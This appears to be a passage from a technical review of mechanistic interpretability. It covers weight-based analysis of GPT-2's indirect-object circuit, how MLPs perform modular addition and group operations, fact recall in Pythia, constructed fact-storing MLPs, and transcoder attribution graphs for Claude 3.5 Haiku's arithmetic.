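Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the pieces that connect heads in this circuit, starting with the composition measure of Elhage and colleagues. The measure was too noisy to use on whole heads in GPT-2 small, where pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Measuring one piece at a time gave much clearer results. One of the 64 output–value pieces in S-inhibition head 8.6 matched the query–key product of name mover 9.9 with a score about five standard deviations above the average for the others. The other S-inhibition heads also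 had one or two such pieces.

They then edited the weights. Setting the singular value of the best-matching piece to zero, in one head at a time, generally reduced the name mover's preference for attending to "Mary" over the first "John" by 7 to 14 per cent, though the edit had little effect in head 7.3. In another test, they kept only the best-matching piece in each S-inhibition head, and the preference fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept only the piece with the largest singular value, it fell to 0.04. Much, but not all, of the signal is therefore in one piece per head, and that piece is not simply the one with the largest singular value.

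Because each piece writes along a single direction, Merullo and colleagues could also test what the signal means. They replaced an S-inhibition head's whole output with a multiple of that direction, which contained no information from the sentence. A multiple of one sign turned the name mover's attention away from whichever name came first in the sentence, and a multiple of the other sign turned it away from the second name, regardless of which name was the right answer. Wang and colleagues had inferred from patching that these heads carry a name's position, and Merullo and colleagues showed that the position is encoded along a direction they had found in the weights.

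The same directions matter in a task with longer lists, where the model has to name the one item left out when a list is repeated. Merullo and colleagues raised the model's accuracy on three-item lists from 64 to 86 per cent by setting the signals from three S-inhibition heads to suit the position of the right answer. With about ten items or more, the settings that pick out each item became small and scattered. The researchers think this is partly why the model does badly on long lists.

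They could also find much of the circuit from the weights without running the model, starting from one piece of S-inhibition head 7.9. This depended on earlier work, because they already knew that head's job and recognised the other heads from Wang and colleagues' list. They say they can't yet read a head's function directly from its weights. They also found no piece that clearly connects the previous-token head to the induction head, although Elhage and colleagues had explained this connection in their small model. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies *parameter decomposition*, which splits a network's weights into simple pieces of which only a few are needed on any one input, to the same two heads, but it also finds no separate piece for the signal "the token after John".

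### Why each head attends where it does

Another group began with the query–key products. With x for the residual stream at the position where the head acts and y for the stream at a position it might attend to, the attention score is

score = σ₁(u₁·x)(v₁·y) + σ₂(u₂·x)(v₂·y) + …

if we leave out biases and scaling. A term is large only when x contains the direction u and y contains the matching direction v.

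In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) found that only a few of the 64 terms usually matter when a head attends strongly to one position. They identify these terms by discarding the largest set that adds up to zero or less. If the terms are 6, 3, 2, −1 and −1, they discard the last three, which add up to zero, and keep 6 and 3. By this rule, S-inhibition head 8.6 consistently uses about six terms. Previous-token head 4.11 relies mainly on one, probably because it only has to detect that two positions are adjacent. Duplicate-token head 3.0 uses many terms, which makes sense for a head that has to compare whole tokens.

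This shows which earlier heads matter, because an earlier head can affect the score only by writing along the directions in those terms. Franco and Crovella traced the circuit backwards from the name movers in this way. About half the heads in a filtered version of their trace were also in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and these shared heads made up 69 per cent of that circuit. The trace also included heads that Wang and colleagues' circuit left out, such as head 2.8, which attends to the verb. When they removed the signal on a single connection, the model nearly always did worse, and when they doubled it, the model did better. These edits barely changed the residual stream as a whole.

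A further version of the group's method, from 2025, looks for the smallest set of signals that cause a head to attend to a given position. The group's latest work is *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, by Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026). Most of the signals they find use a single singular direction, and the average graph for this task in GPT-2 small has 154 connections instead of 639. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from texts where it was strong. For 63 per cent of the signals, the description picked out such texts better than chance. They acknowledge that this is a weak test, and only 31 per cent of signals passed it in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

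They also found that GPT-2 small uses different signals for "Mary and John … John" than for "John and Mary … John". The original diagram therefore combines at least two ways of finding the answer. This agrees with Miller and colleagues, who found that the circuit's faithfulness score is consistently higher when the subject's name comes first.

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) applied the decomposition to the MLP layers as well and trained a mask to keep as few singular directions as possible. With about 9 per cent of the directions, the model gave the same prediction as the original 77 per cent of the time. In name mover 9.6, they describe one direction that separates names from actions such as "went" and another that responds to the first token of the text. They base these descriptions on activations and acknowledge that they haven't established what each direction causes.

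### Which steps the weights now explain

Researchers have derived some steps of this circuit from the weights, at least in part:

| Heads | What the weights show | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | They copy names, and S-inhibition heads steer them through a few directions | How earlier layers build the features that mark a word as a name |
| S-inhibition heads | Most write the position signal largely along one direction each | Why they attend to the second "John" |
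| Duplicate-token heads | Two directions in head 3.0 carry the signal that a token is a repeat | How the head obtains the position of the earlier copy |
| Previous-token and induction heads | Head 4.11 finds the previous token mainly through one direction | How the induction heads turn a match into a position |
| Negative name movers | Head 10.7 attends to predicted tokens and lowers their logits | When it acts and how strongly |
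| Backup name movers | They attend less to names that the name movers copy | Which part of the name movers' output controls them |

The best-explained connection runs from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. Merullo and colleagues predicted from the weights which piece would matter, confirmed this by editing it, and worked out what it represents. They still needed the earlier component-level account to know which heads to examine, and they had to run the model to interpret the direction. Franco and Crovella's method also takes its directions from the weights, but it depends even more on activations, because the directions a head uses change with the input.

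Most of this work also leaves out the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues could ablate any single MLP layer except the first without much harm, but when they ablated all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The diagram of 26 heads does not explain why.

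## MLP layers: modular addition explained, factual recall not

The MLP layers missing from the diagram of 26 heads make up a large part of the model, since each MLP in GPT-2 small has about twice as many weights as the 12 attention heads in the same layer. Researchers have explained in considerable detail how an MLP works in small networks that do arithmetic, but they have had much less success with the MLPs that store facts in language models.

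### Why an MLP is harder to read than a head

An attention head is linear once its attention shares are fixed, so we can study its output–value product without knowing the input. An MLP computes W_out ReLU(W_in x), and because of the ReLU, we can't multiply the two matrices together.

The paired edge filters in InceptionV1 show the difficulty. Together they give the absolute value of d, but multiplying the weights as though the ReLU weren't there gives d − d, which is always 0. In general, each neuron is either on or off, and each pattern of on and off neurons gives a different matrix, so 512 neurons can give up to 2⁵¹² matrices.

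Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, compare how much we have to write down with and without nonlinearities. Ten square matrices of the same size multiply into one matrix of that size, but with a ReLU between each matrix and the next, we generally need all ten. We could instead list the MLP's output for every possible input, but Yip and colleagues say such a list gives no understanding, because making it takes as much work as running the network.

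### Adding on a circle

The best-studied MLPs belong to networks that do modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Clock arithmetic is an example, since three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it began to get nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

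Nanda and colleagues concluded that the trained network places the numbers on a circle and adds angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
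3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the cosine of 0 is 1. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

Here is 4 + 3 modulo 5. With k = 1, each step around the circle is 72 degrees, so 4 is at 288 degrees and 3 is at 216. Their cosines are 0.31 and −0.81, and their sines are −0.95 and −0.59. Step 2 gives a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59, which is the point at 144 degrees, or two steps around. The scores are:

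| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads its neighbours by only 0.69. With two, it leads every other answer by 2.5.

Much of the evidence comes from the weights. Only six frequencies are substantial in the embedding, and the rest of the network makes significant use of five of them. The matrix from the neurons to the scores is almost exactly a sum of ten terms, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size. Nanda and colleagues measured the neurons' activations along those ten directions and found that the cosine and sine of w(a + b), for each frequency w, explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variation.

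Ablations support this explanation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70 per cent. Without the ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing among the 113 answers at random. Nanda and colleagues also used the algorithm to follow training. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, well before the network suddenly began to succeed on new pairs.

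But step 2 requires multiplication, and a ReLU neuron only adds its weighted inputs and sets negative totals to zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that the products this step needs are present in the neurons' output, and found that a formula with products of sines and cosines at a single frequency fits 433 of the 512 neurons well. They did not explain how neurons that don't multiply come to fit such a formula. The weights on either side of the MLP were well explained, but the account of the MLP itself was still at the component level.

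### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change to the architecture seemed to produce a different algorithm. They trained some networks to add modulo 59 with ordinary attention, and others with every head attending equally to all positions. They concluded that the networks with ordinary attention used the algorithm above, which they named the *Clock*, and that the others used one they called the *Pizza*.

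The Pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle, a point it can compute using only addition. On a clock face, for example, 12 and 2, 11 and 3, and 6 and 8 all add up to 14, which is 2 o'clock. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie towards 1 o'clock, and the midpoint of the third lies in the opposite direction, towards 7 o'clock. Each sum has its own line through the centre, and the midpoints of all pairs with that sum lie on it. So the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on, much as you could tell which slice of a pizza a piece of topping is on.

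The algorithm has a weakness. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, which is on every line. In general the score for c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

and the first factor, which the Clock does not have, shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. A network can make up for this by using several circles with different frequencies, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with constant attention only a single circle, its accuracy fell to 33 per cent.

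*The Clock and the Pizza* found that the score of the right answer depended strongly on a − b in the constant-attention network, as expected from the extra factor, but hardly at all in the ordinary network. It also compared how much a score changed after a slight change to a's embedding and after the same change to b's. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the effects should be identical. Their similarity was 99 per cent in the constant-attention network and 33 per cent in the ordinary one. When single circles were isolated in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula 75 per cent.

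On this evidence, the first account was too specific. It described one network correctly, but a slightly different network reached perfect accuracy using a different method. Only about a third of the one-layer networks, and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain those.

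### How ReLU neurons double an angle

A Pizza network must turn midpoints towards 1 o'clock (30 degrees) and midpoints towards 7 o'clock (210 degrees) into the same answer, 2 (60 degrees). Doubling the angle does this, because twice 30 is 60 and twice 210 is 420, which is the same direction as 60. Zhong and colleagues listed the MLP's outputs for every input and established that it doubles angles. Yip and colleagues explained how it does so.

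They found that each neuron has a preferred direction φ. If the midpoint lies in the direction s, the neuron's activation is proportional to ReLU(cos(s − φ)), so the neuron is active only when the midpoint is within 90 degrees of φ. The neuron then writes along the direction 2φ. Here is a version with five neurons:

| Preferred direction | Writes along | Activation if the midpoint is at 30° | Activation if it is at 210° |
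|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0.87 | 0 |
| 72° | 144° | 0.74 | 0 |
| 144° | 288° | 0 | 0.41 |
| 216° | 72° | 0 | 0.99 |
| 288° | 216° | 0 | 0.21 |

We can draw an arrow for each neuron along its "writes along" direction, with a length equal to the neuron's activation. The arrows add up to (0.27, 0.44) for both midpoints, even though the two midpoints activate entirely different neurons. That point lies at about 59 degrees, very close to 60.

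With infinitely many evenly spaced neurons, the sum becomes an integral that gives exactly the right score:

∫ ReLU(cos(s − φ)) cos(2φ − wc) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − wc), where 2s = w(a + b)

A finite MLP approximates this integral by adding up rectangles under a curve, one from each neuron, so the network doesn't multiply anything. The products that Nanda and colleagues found in their network's neurons may arise in a similar way, though Yip and colleagues studied only networks with constant attention.

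In the network they examined most closely, the angle of a neuron's output direction was almost exactly twice the angle of its preferred direction, and the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent. They also calculated from the weights an upper limit on this error that holds for every input. The limit was much looser, at 48 to 70 per cent, and they say this is because they don't fully understand how the unevenly spaced rectangles make up for each other.

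Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron's input and output frequencies matched. Of those 100, 78 clearly showed the doubling at all their main frequencies, and 54 had roughly even spacing.

They also found that the Pizza formula explained 86 per cent of the variation in the whole network's scores, while the Clock formula explained 98 per cent, even though this was supposed to be a Pizza network. The gap arose because the Pizza formula leaves out a weaker response that most neurons have at twice their main frequency. This response adds most to the right answer when a and b are on opposite sides of the main circle, which is where the Pizza method fails. Zhong and colleagues had noticed circles at these doubled frequencies in their own network, but thought they no longer played a significant role in its predictions.

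Neither earlier account explained the MLP, and the Pizza formula also left out a term that makes the network more reliable. The corrected account derives what the MLP does from its weights and the ReLU, which few explanations of trained MLPs do.

### Shuffles instead of sums

Modular addition is the simplest case of a *group*, a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and each can be undone. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group, in which the order of two operations matters.

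Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a single algorithm for all such tasks. It uses a *representation*, which writes each operation as a matrix so that multiplying two matrices matches doing one operation after the other. The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them in the MLP, and scores each candidate c by undoing c and taking the *trace* of the result, the sum of its diagonal entries. For one representation of the rearrangements, the trace is the number of objects back in their original places, minus one, so it is 4 if c is right and at most 2 if c is wrong. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the earlier algorithm is a special case.

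In a network trained on the 120 rearrangements, two representations explained 85 per cent of the variation in the scores, and keeping only these two reduced the loss by 70 per cent. Stander and others studied the same kind of network and gave a quite different explanation. In their account, each neuron sorts the rearrangements into sets called *cosets*, such as all those that move object 2 to place 4, and the network finds the answer by ruling out cosets.

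Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure in the weights that both earlier analyses had missed. For example, in a version with three objects, suppose the first operation swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, and the second swaps those in places 2 and 3. Together they move the object in place 1 to place 3, the one in place 2 to place 1, and the one in place 3 to place 2.

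There is a neuron for each combination of a starting place and a final place. The network also gives each place a number, here 1, 0 and −1 for places 1, 2 and 3. The neuron for "from 1 to 3" compares two places in the middle of the process: the place that the second operation empties into place 3, and the place to which the first operation moves the object from place 1. It subtracts the second place's number from the first's and applies a ReLU. If they are the same place, the object really does go from 1 to 3, and the neuron outputs 0. The nine neurons output:

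| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each neuron lowers the score of every candidate that includes that neuron's move. The right answer makes the moves 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2, so it loses 0 + 0 + 0. The candidate that leaves everything in place loses 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and the other four lose 1 or 2. The right answer always scores highest if the three numbers are different, because a wrong candidate's differences before the ReLU add up to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is positive and lowers its score.

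The two rival accounts each described a real property of the neurons' weights, which come from a single representation and are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have both properties exactly when they have the structure above. Both accounts were incomplete because neither determined how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues' claim that the ReLUs multiply matrices is also hard to take literally, since the neurons in this circuit compare numbers and rule out candidates.

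The new account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The more common one needs at least 25 neurons for a complete circuit, while the other needs at least 100.

But it fits only about half of the 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained on five objects. They found this when they tried to prove from the weights how accurate each network must be and got no useful result for many of them. In some of these networks, the numbers attached to the middle places differed between neurons, and in others, some combinations had no neuron. Interventions would have been a weaker check. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions that Stander and others had used to support the coset account, this time on a network that could not have been working that way, and the results still seemed to support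 it.

Mathematicians can prove that the representation algorithm is correct, but only experiments can show that trained networks use it, a distinction from *Math for AI safety* (2026) that applies to all of this work. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) has since narrowed the gap a little by proving that, in the networks it analyses, training leads each neuron to a single representation.

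### One abstract algorithm for all of them?

By 2024 there were several explanations of how neural networks do modular addition. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that these all describe versions of the same algorithm, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. Several numbers fit each remainder, but only 8 fits both.

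A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors to divide by, but each frequency still narrows down the answer approximately. In the sum modulo 5 above, the first frequency gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and the second to 0, 2 and 4, so only 2 gets a positive score from both. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies a network needs to clearly separate the right answer from the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In the networks they trained, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

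They also found that the total input to most first-layer neurons is a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no product of the two. This held for MLPs and for transformers with either kind of attention. Nanda and colleagues had fitted products to their neurons, but this seeming conflict arises partly because they fitted the activations after the ReLU, which can create the appearance of products. In later layers of deeper transformers, products were already present before the ReLU.

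By their standard, the earlier accounts were too specific. McCracken and colleagues get this generality by deliberately leaving out how the weights compute the activations. In their algorithm, neurons at several frequencies pick out overlapping groups of candidates. This description fits very different circuits and predicts little about the effect of editing a particular weight. It is a schema in Machamer and colleagues' sense, and Yip and colleagues supply the missing details for networks with constant attention. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar account of two-layer networks, in which the network combines the frequencies by majority vote. It adds that frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that which one wins depends on their initial size and alignment.

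Several of the same researchers make a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), where they dispute that trained networks use the Clock at all. They took one Clock network and one Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, and examined all the neurons of the same frequency together. In both networks, the totals entering these neurons formed a flat disc, as midpoints would produce, and two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variation. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two kinds of attention again gave almost the same results. Only MLPs that received a and b as separate inputs formed a different shape, the surface of a doughnut, and the disc is a flattened version of it.

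If they are right, the Clock wrongly describes what reaches the MLP, even in the kind of network for which Nanda and colleagues proposed it. Its account of the circles, the angle of the sum and how the network reads off the answer would still hold. Zhong and colleagues' tests on the scores are weaker evidence for the Clock than they seemed, because Yip and colleagues had already found a network that works with midpoints and still has Clock-like scores. But Zhong and colleagues also isolated single circles in the ordinary network, and its accuracy still did not depend on a − b. A shared disc doesn't obviously explain that, so the two kinds of network may still differ.

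### Looking up an athlete's sport

Language models also use MLPs to recall facts. The usual account largely follows a 2023 study by Geva and others. Suppose a model has to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Early MLP layers first add information about Jordan to the representation at the last token of his name. Later attention heads then move information from there to the end of the prompt and extract the sport, so the model predicts "basketball". This account describes where the fact appears and how it moves through the model, but it doesn't explain how the early MLP layers add the information.

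Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain that first step neuron by neuron in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind. They chose a narrow task, identifying whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They studied it in Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

The Google DeepMind team first worked out the circuit at the level of components, then removed everything that seemed unnecessary for the task. Only five MLP layers remained of the first step. Their input was the sum of the representations of the tokens in the athlete's name, and their output contained a direction for each sport. This reduced model gave the right sport for 86 per cent of a filtered set of athletes. The team had not trained it to do this, so its computation was part of how the language model worked.

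Its task requires a nonlinearity. Suppose Adam Smith and Brian Jones play basketball, while Adam Jones and Brian Smith play baseball. If each first name and each surname added a fixed amount to a person's score for basketball, the two basketball players' scores would have the same total as the two baseball players' scores, so the basketball players could not both score higher than the baseball players. The network therefore needs a component that responds to the combination of names, as neuron Q in the earlier toy network responds only when both inputs are on.

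The team rejected the simplest hypothesis, that individual neurons do this in one step by recognising certain full names directly from their tokens and writing the sport into the residual stream. If that were true, the five layers should not need each other's results, but performance suffered when the team cut the connections between the layers.

A second hypothesis divided the work into two stages. The early layers would scramble the tokens of each name into a code unlike any other name's, as a computer does when it hashes a password, and the later layers would look up the sport for that code. The evidence was mixed. The early layers do seem to scramble invented names as well as real ones. If they did nothing else, though, the sport should be unreadable until the lookup, but the team could partly read it well before the last of the five layers. The strict version of the hypothesis therefore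 failed too, and the looser version did not explain what any given neuron does.

The team stopped there and considered that it had mostly failed at its more ambitious goal. Superposition was part of the difficulty, since each fact seemed to involve many neurons, which also seemed to be involved in many other facts. The team also came to doubt that a neat explanation existed. Modular addition follows a rule, so a short formula can replace thousands of separate cases, but no rule connects athletes' names to their sports. Knowing what one Smith plays doesn't help predict what another plays. The network can output the right sport even if its intermediate values mean nothing to a person. The team suggested that for many purposes it may be enough to treat the early MLPs as a lookup table and study what later layers do with the result.

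That is a reasonable place to stop for someone who wants to know where a model keeps a fact. But it leaves a gap by the earlier tests for omissions, because nobody can explain how the step labelled "lookup" works, and the missing detail affects predictions. Someone who changes a few of the weights in these layers can't tell in advance which athletes the model will get wrong. The lack of a rule behind the facts only partly explains this gap, since the model may store arbitrary facts by a method that isn't arbitrary. A general account of that method would be useful even if it included nothing memorable about any one athlete.

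### MLPs built to store facts

Several researchers have approached the problem from the other direction, by writing down weights that are certain to store a given list of facts. The oldest idea is an *associative memory*. Let each subject have a vector s and each answer a vector t, and add one matrix for each fact:

W = t₁s₁ᵀ + t₂s₂ᵀ + …

If all the vectors have length 1, then W applied to s₁ gives t₁ + (s₂·s₁)t₂ + …. When the subjects' vectors are nearly at right angles, the later terms are small and t₁ gets the highest score. For example, with two facts and s₂·s₁ = 0.1, the result is t₁ + 0.1t₂. As the number of facts grows, the small terms add up and eventually cause errors. Nichani and others showed in 2024 that memories of this kind, including ones built from MLPs, can store a number of facts roughly proportional to their number of parameters.

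Later constructions use fewer parameters and fit better into a transformer. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) describe an encoder followed by a decoder that works for almost any set of subject and answer vectors. The number of facts it stores per parameter grows in the same way as in MLPs trained by gradient descent. They also identify a property of the answer vectors that predicts this growth for constructed and trained MLPs. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives an explicit formula for the weights. Inside a transformer, these MLPs need 15 to 63 times fewer parameters than earlier constructions to store the same number of facts. Both papers show that replacing a small transformer's whole MLP with a newly built one can change the facts the transformer recalls.

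These results explain how an MLP could store facts as efficiently as trained networks do. *MLPs are Hebbians* argues that earlier constructions and interpretability work could not account for this efficiency. The closest evidence so far that trained networks use the same method is that their capacity grows in the same way, but this is weak evidence because very different ways of storing facts could produce the same growth. For modular addition, Yip and colleagues looked inside trained networks and found that neurons write at twice the angle they read, as their formula requires. The comparable step for fact storage would be to find the encoder and decoder, or the pieces of the explicit formula, in the weights of a trained language model.

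## Feature graphs in large language models, and what they leave unexplained

Researchers who couldn't interpret a language model's MLP layers trained a replacement network to imitate them using units that are easier to interpret, then traced circuits through it. By 2025, the company Anthropic had used this method to diagram how one of its commercial Claude models adds two numbers. Every connection in these diagrams has a value calculated from weights, but many of those weights belong to the replacement network.

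### From autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder, such as the one Gorton used to find the missing curve detectors, rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) built circuits in language models from such features instead of whole heads or neurons. They used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to a behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. In one experiment, a classifier meant to identify people's professions from short biographies had come to rely on gender. Removing the features that seemed to concern gender greatly reduced this reliance.

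Autoencoders lose information, however. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The conversion into computing power is rough, but predictions could be even worse with a circuit, which needs autoencoders at several layers.

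Tracing one feature's effect on another through an MLP layer is also difficult. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), an autoencoder's feature is typically a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so one has to follow all of them.

A *transcoder* avoids this by imitating the MLP itself. It receives the MLP's input x and learns to produce the MLP's output:

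a = e·x if e·x is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise

MLP output ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each feature reads along a direction e and writes along a direction d. Training penalises both output errors and active features, so most features have activation a = 0 on any given input. If one feature writes along d and a feature in a later layer reads along e, their direct connection has strength d·e.

### A model with its MLPs replaced

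*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used *cross-layer transcoders*, in which each feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This makes circuits shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders reduced them all to features in the first layer.

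The shorter graph may also be less accurate. The ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph omits part of the mechanism.

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder, while keeping the attention heads, gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of the prompts tested. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excludes very easy predictions. They also trained a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Its reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the research model's transcoder.

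A replacement that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's at every layer and position, and add these differences back as constants. They also hold the attention shares, and the numbers that rescale the residual stream, at their values from the original run. This construction guarantees that the local model gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match isn't evidence that the two work the same way.

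### What an edge measures

An *attribution graph* shows how the local replacement model produces its output on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. For two features, s and t, the value of the edge is

edge from s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ

wₛₜ = sum over layers ℓ of dₛ,ℓᵀ Jℓ eₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of s, dₛ,ℓ is the direction along which s writes at layer ℓ, and eₜ is the direction along which t reads. The matrix Jℓ gives how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ and the position of s affects the stream that t reads. Since the attention shares and the rescaling stay fixed, this effect travels only through the stream itself and the heads' output–value products.

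Suppose s and t are at the same position, s has an activation of 2 and writes at a single layer, and d·e = 0.5. If the stream is the only path between them, the edge is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Now suppose s is at an earlier position, and the only path to t is through a head that gives that position 40 per cent of its attention. If the head's output–value product maps d to a vector whose dot product with e is 0.5, the edge is 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. Apart from constants, the edges into t add up to the total that is compared with t's threshold.

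The graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. They then manually group features with similar roles. For example, three features that respond to different forms of the word "digital" become one group when it matters only that the word starts with D.

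### Adding 36 and 59

The clearest example is Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The graph has several paths that work in parallel. Here are two of them:

| Step | Path for the last digit | Path for the approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Features for 36 | Ends in 6 | Is around 30 |
| Features for 59 | Ends in 9 | Is around 59 |
| Lookup features at "=" | One number ends in 6, the other in 9 | The two numbers are roughly these sizes |
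| Features for the sum | Ends in 5 | Is around 92 |

A third path gives the size with medium precision. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so together the paths determine the answer. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last few layers.

Like neuron Q in the earlier toy network, a lookup feature is active only when both its inputs are present. Ameisen and colleagues show that the model needs this step, for the same reason that fixed scores for first names and surnames couldn't identify an athlete's sport. A single feature covering all digit pairs that add up to 5 would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and adding a fixed score for each digit can't produce that pattern.

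To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features in the original model to the negative of their usual values. Doing this to the "ends in 6" group suppressed the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model output 98. The experiments support the division into separate paths better than they support any exact account of the arithmetic. The 98 could be explained by the model adding 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but the same reasoning predicts 92 when "ends in 9" is suppressed, and the model output 91.

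Addition is also unusually easy to check. Ameisen and colleagues could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. Even so, they made many mistakes when labelling these features from ordinary text. They took one lookup feature for "6 and 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5" because of the text that followed. For features that involve refusing a request or recognising a famous person, researchers have no complete list of cases to expose such mistakes.

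In a study from about the same time, Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how language models represent numbers and found components that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They proposed that the models use a version of the Clock algorithm from modular addition. Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary, and their own features as high- and low-precision versions of the same method. But some important features, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit a description based on repeating waves.

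### What the graphs leave out

The most serious omission is why attention heads attend to particular words. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an induction head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. The attribution graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" raised the score of "Sally" as the next word. Elhage and colleagues had explained how such a head chooses where to attend in a two-layer model four years earlier, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might count as a step backwards in this respect. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph shows it copying the letter of the correct answer, B, but not how it identified the right date.

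The graphs also don't explain where their error nodes come from, even though these nodes affect others. In one published graph, about 61 per cent of the influence on the output could follow a path from the prompt's tokens through features alone, compared with 37 per cent for ordinary transcoders. Errors matter most on unusual text. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph couldn't explain why the model refused.

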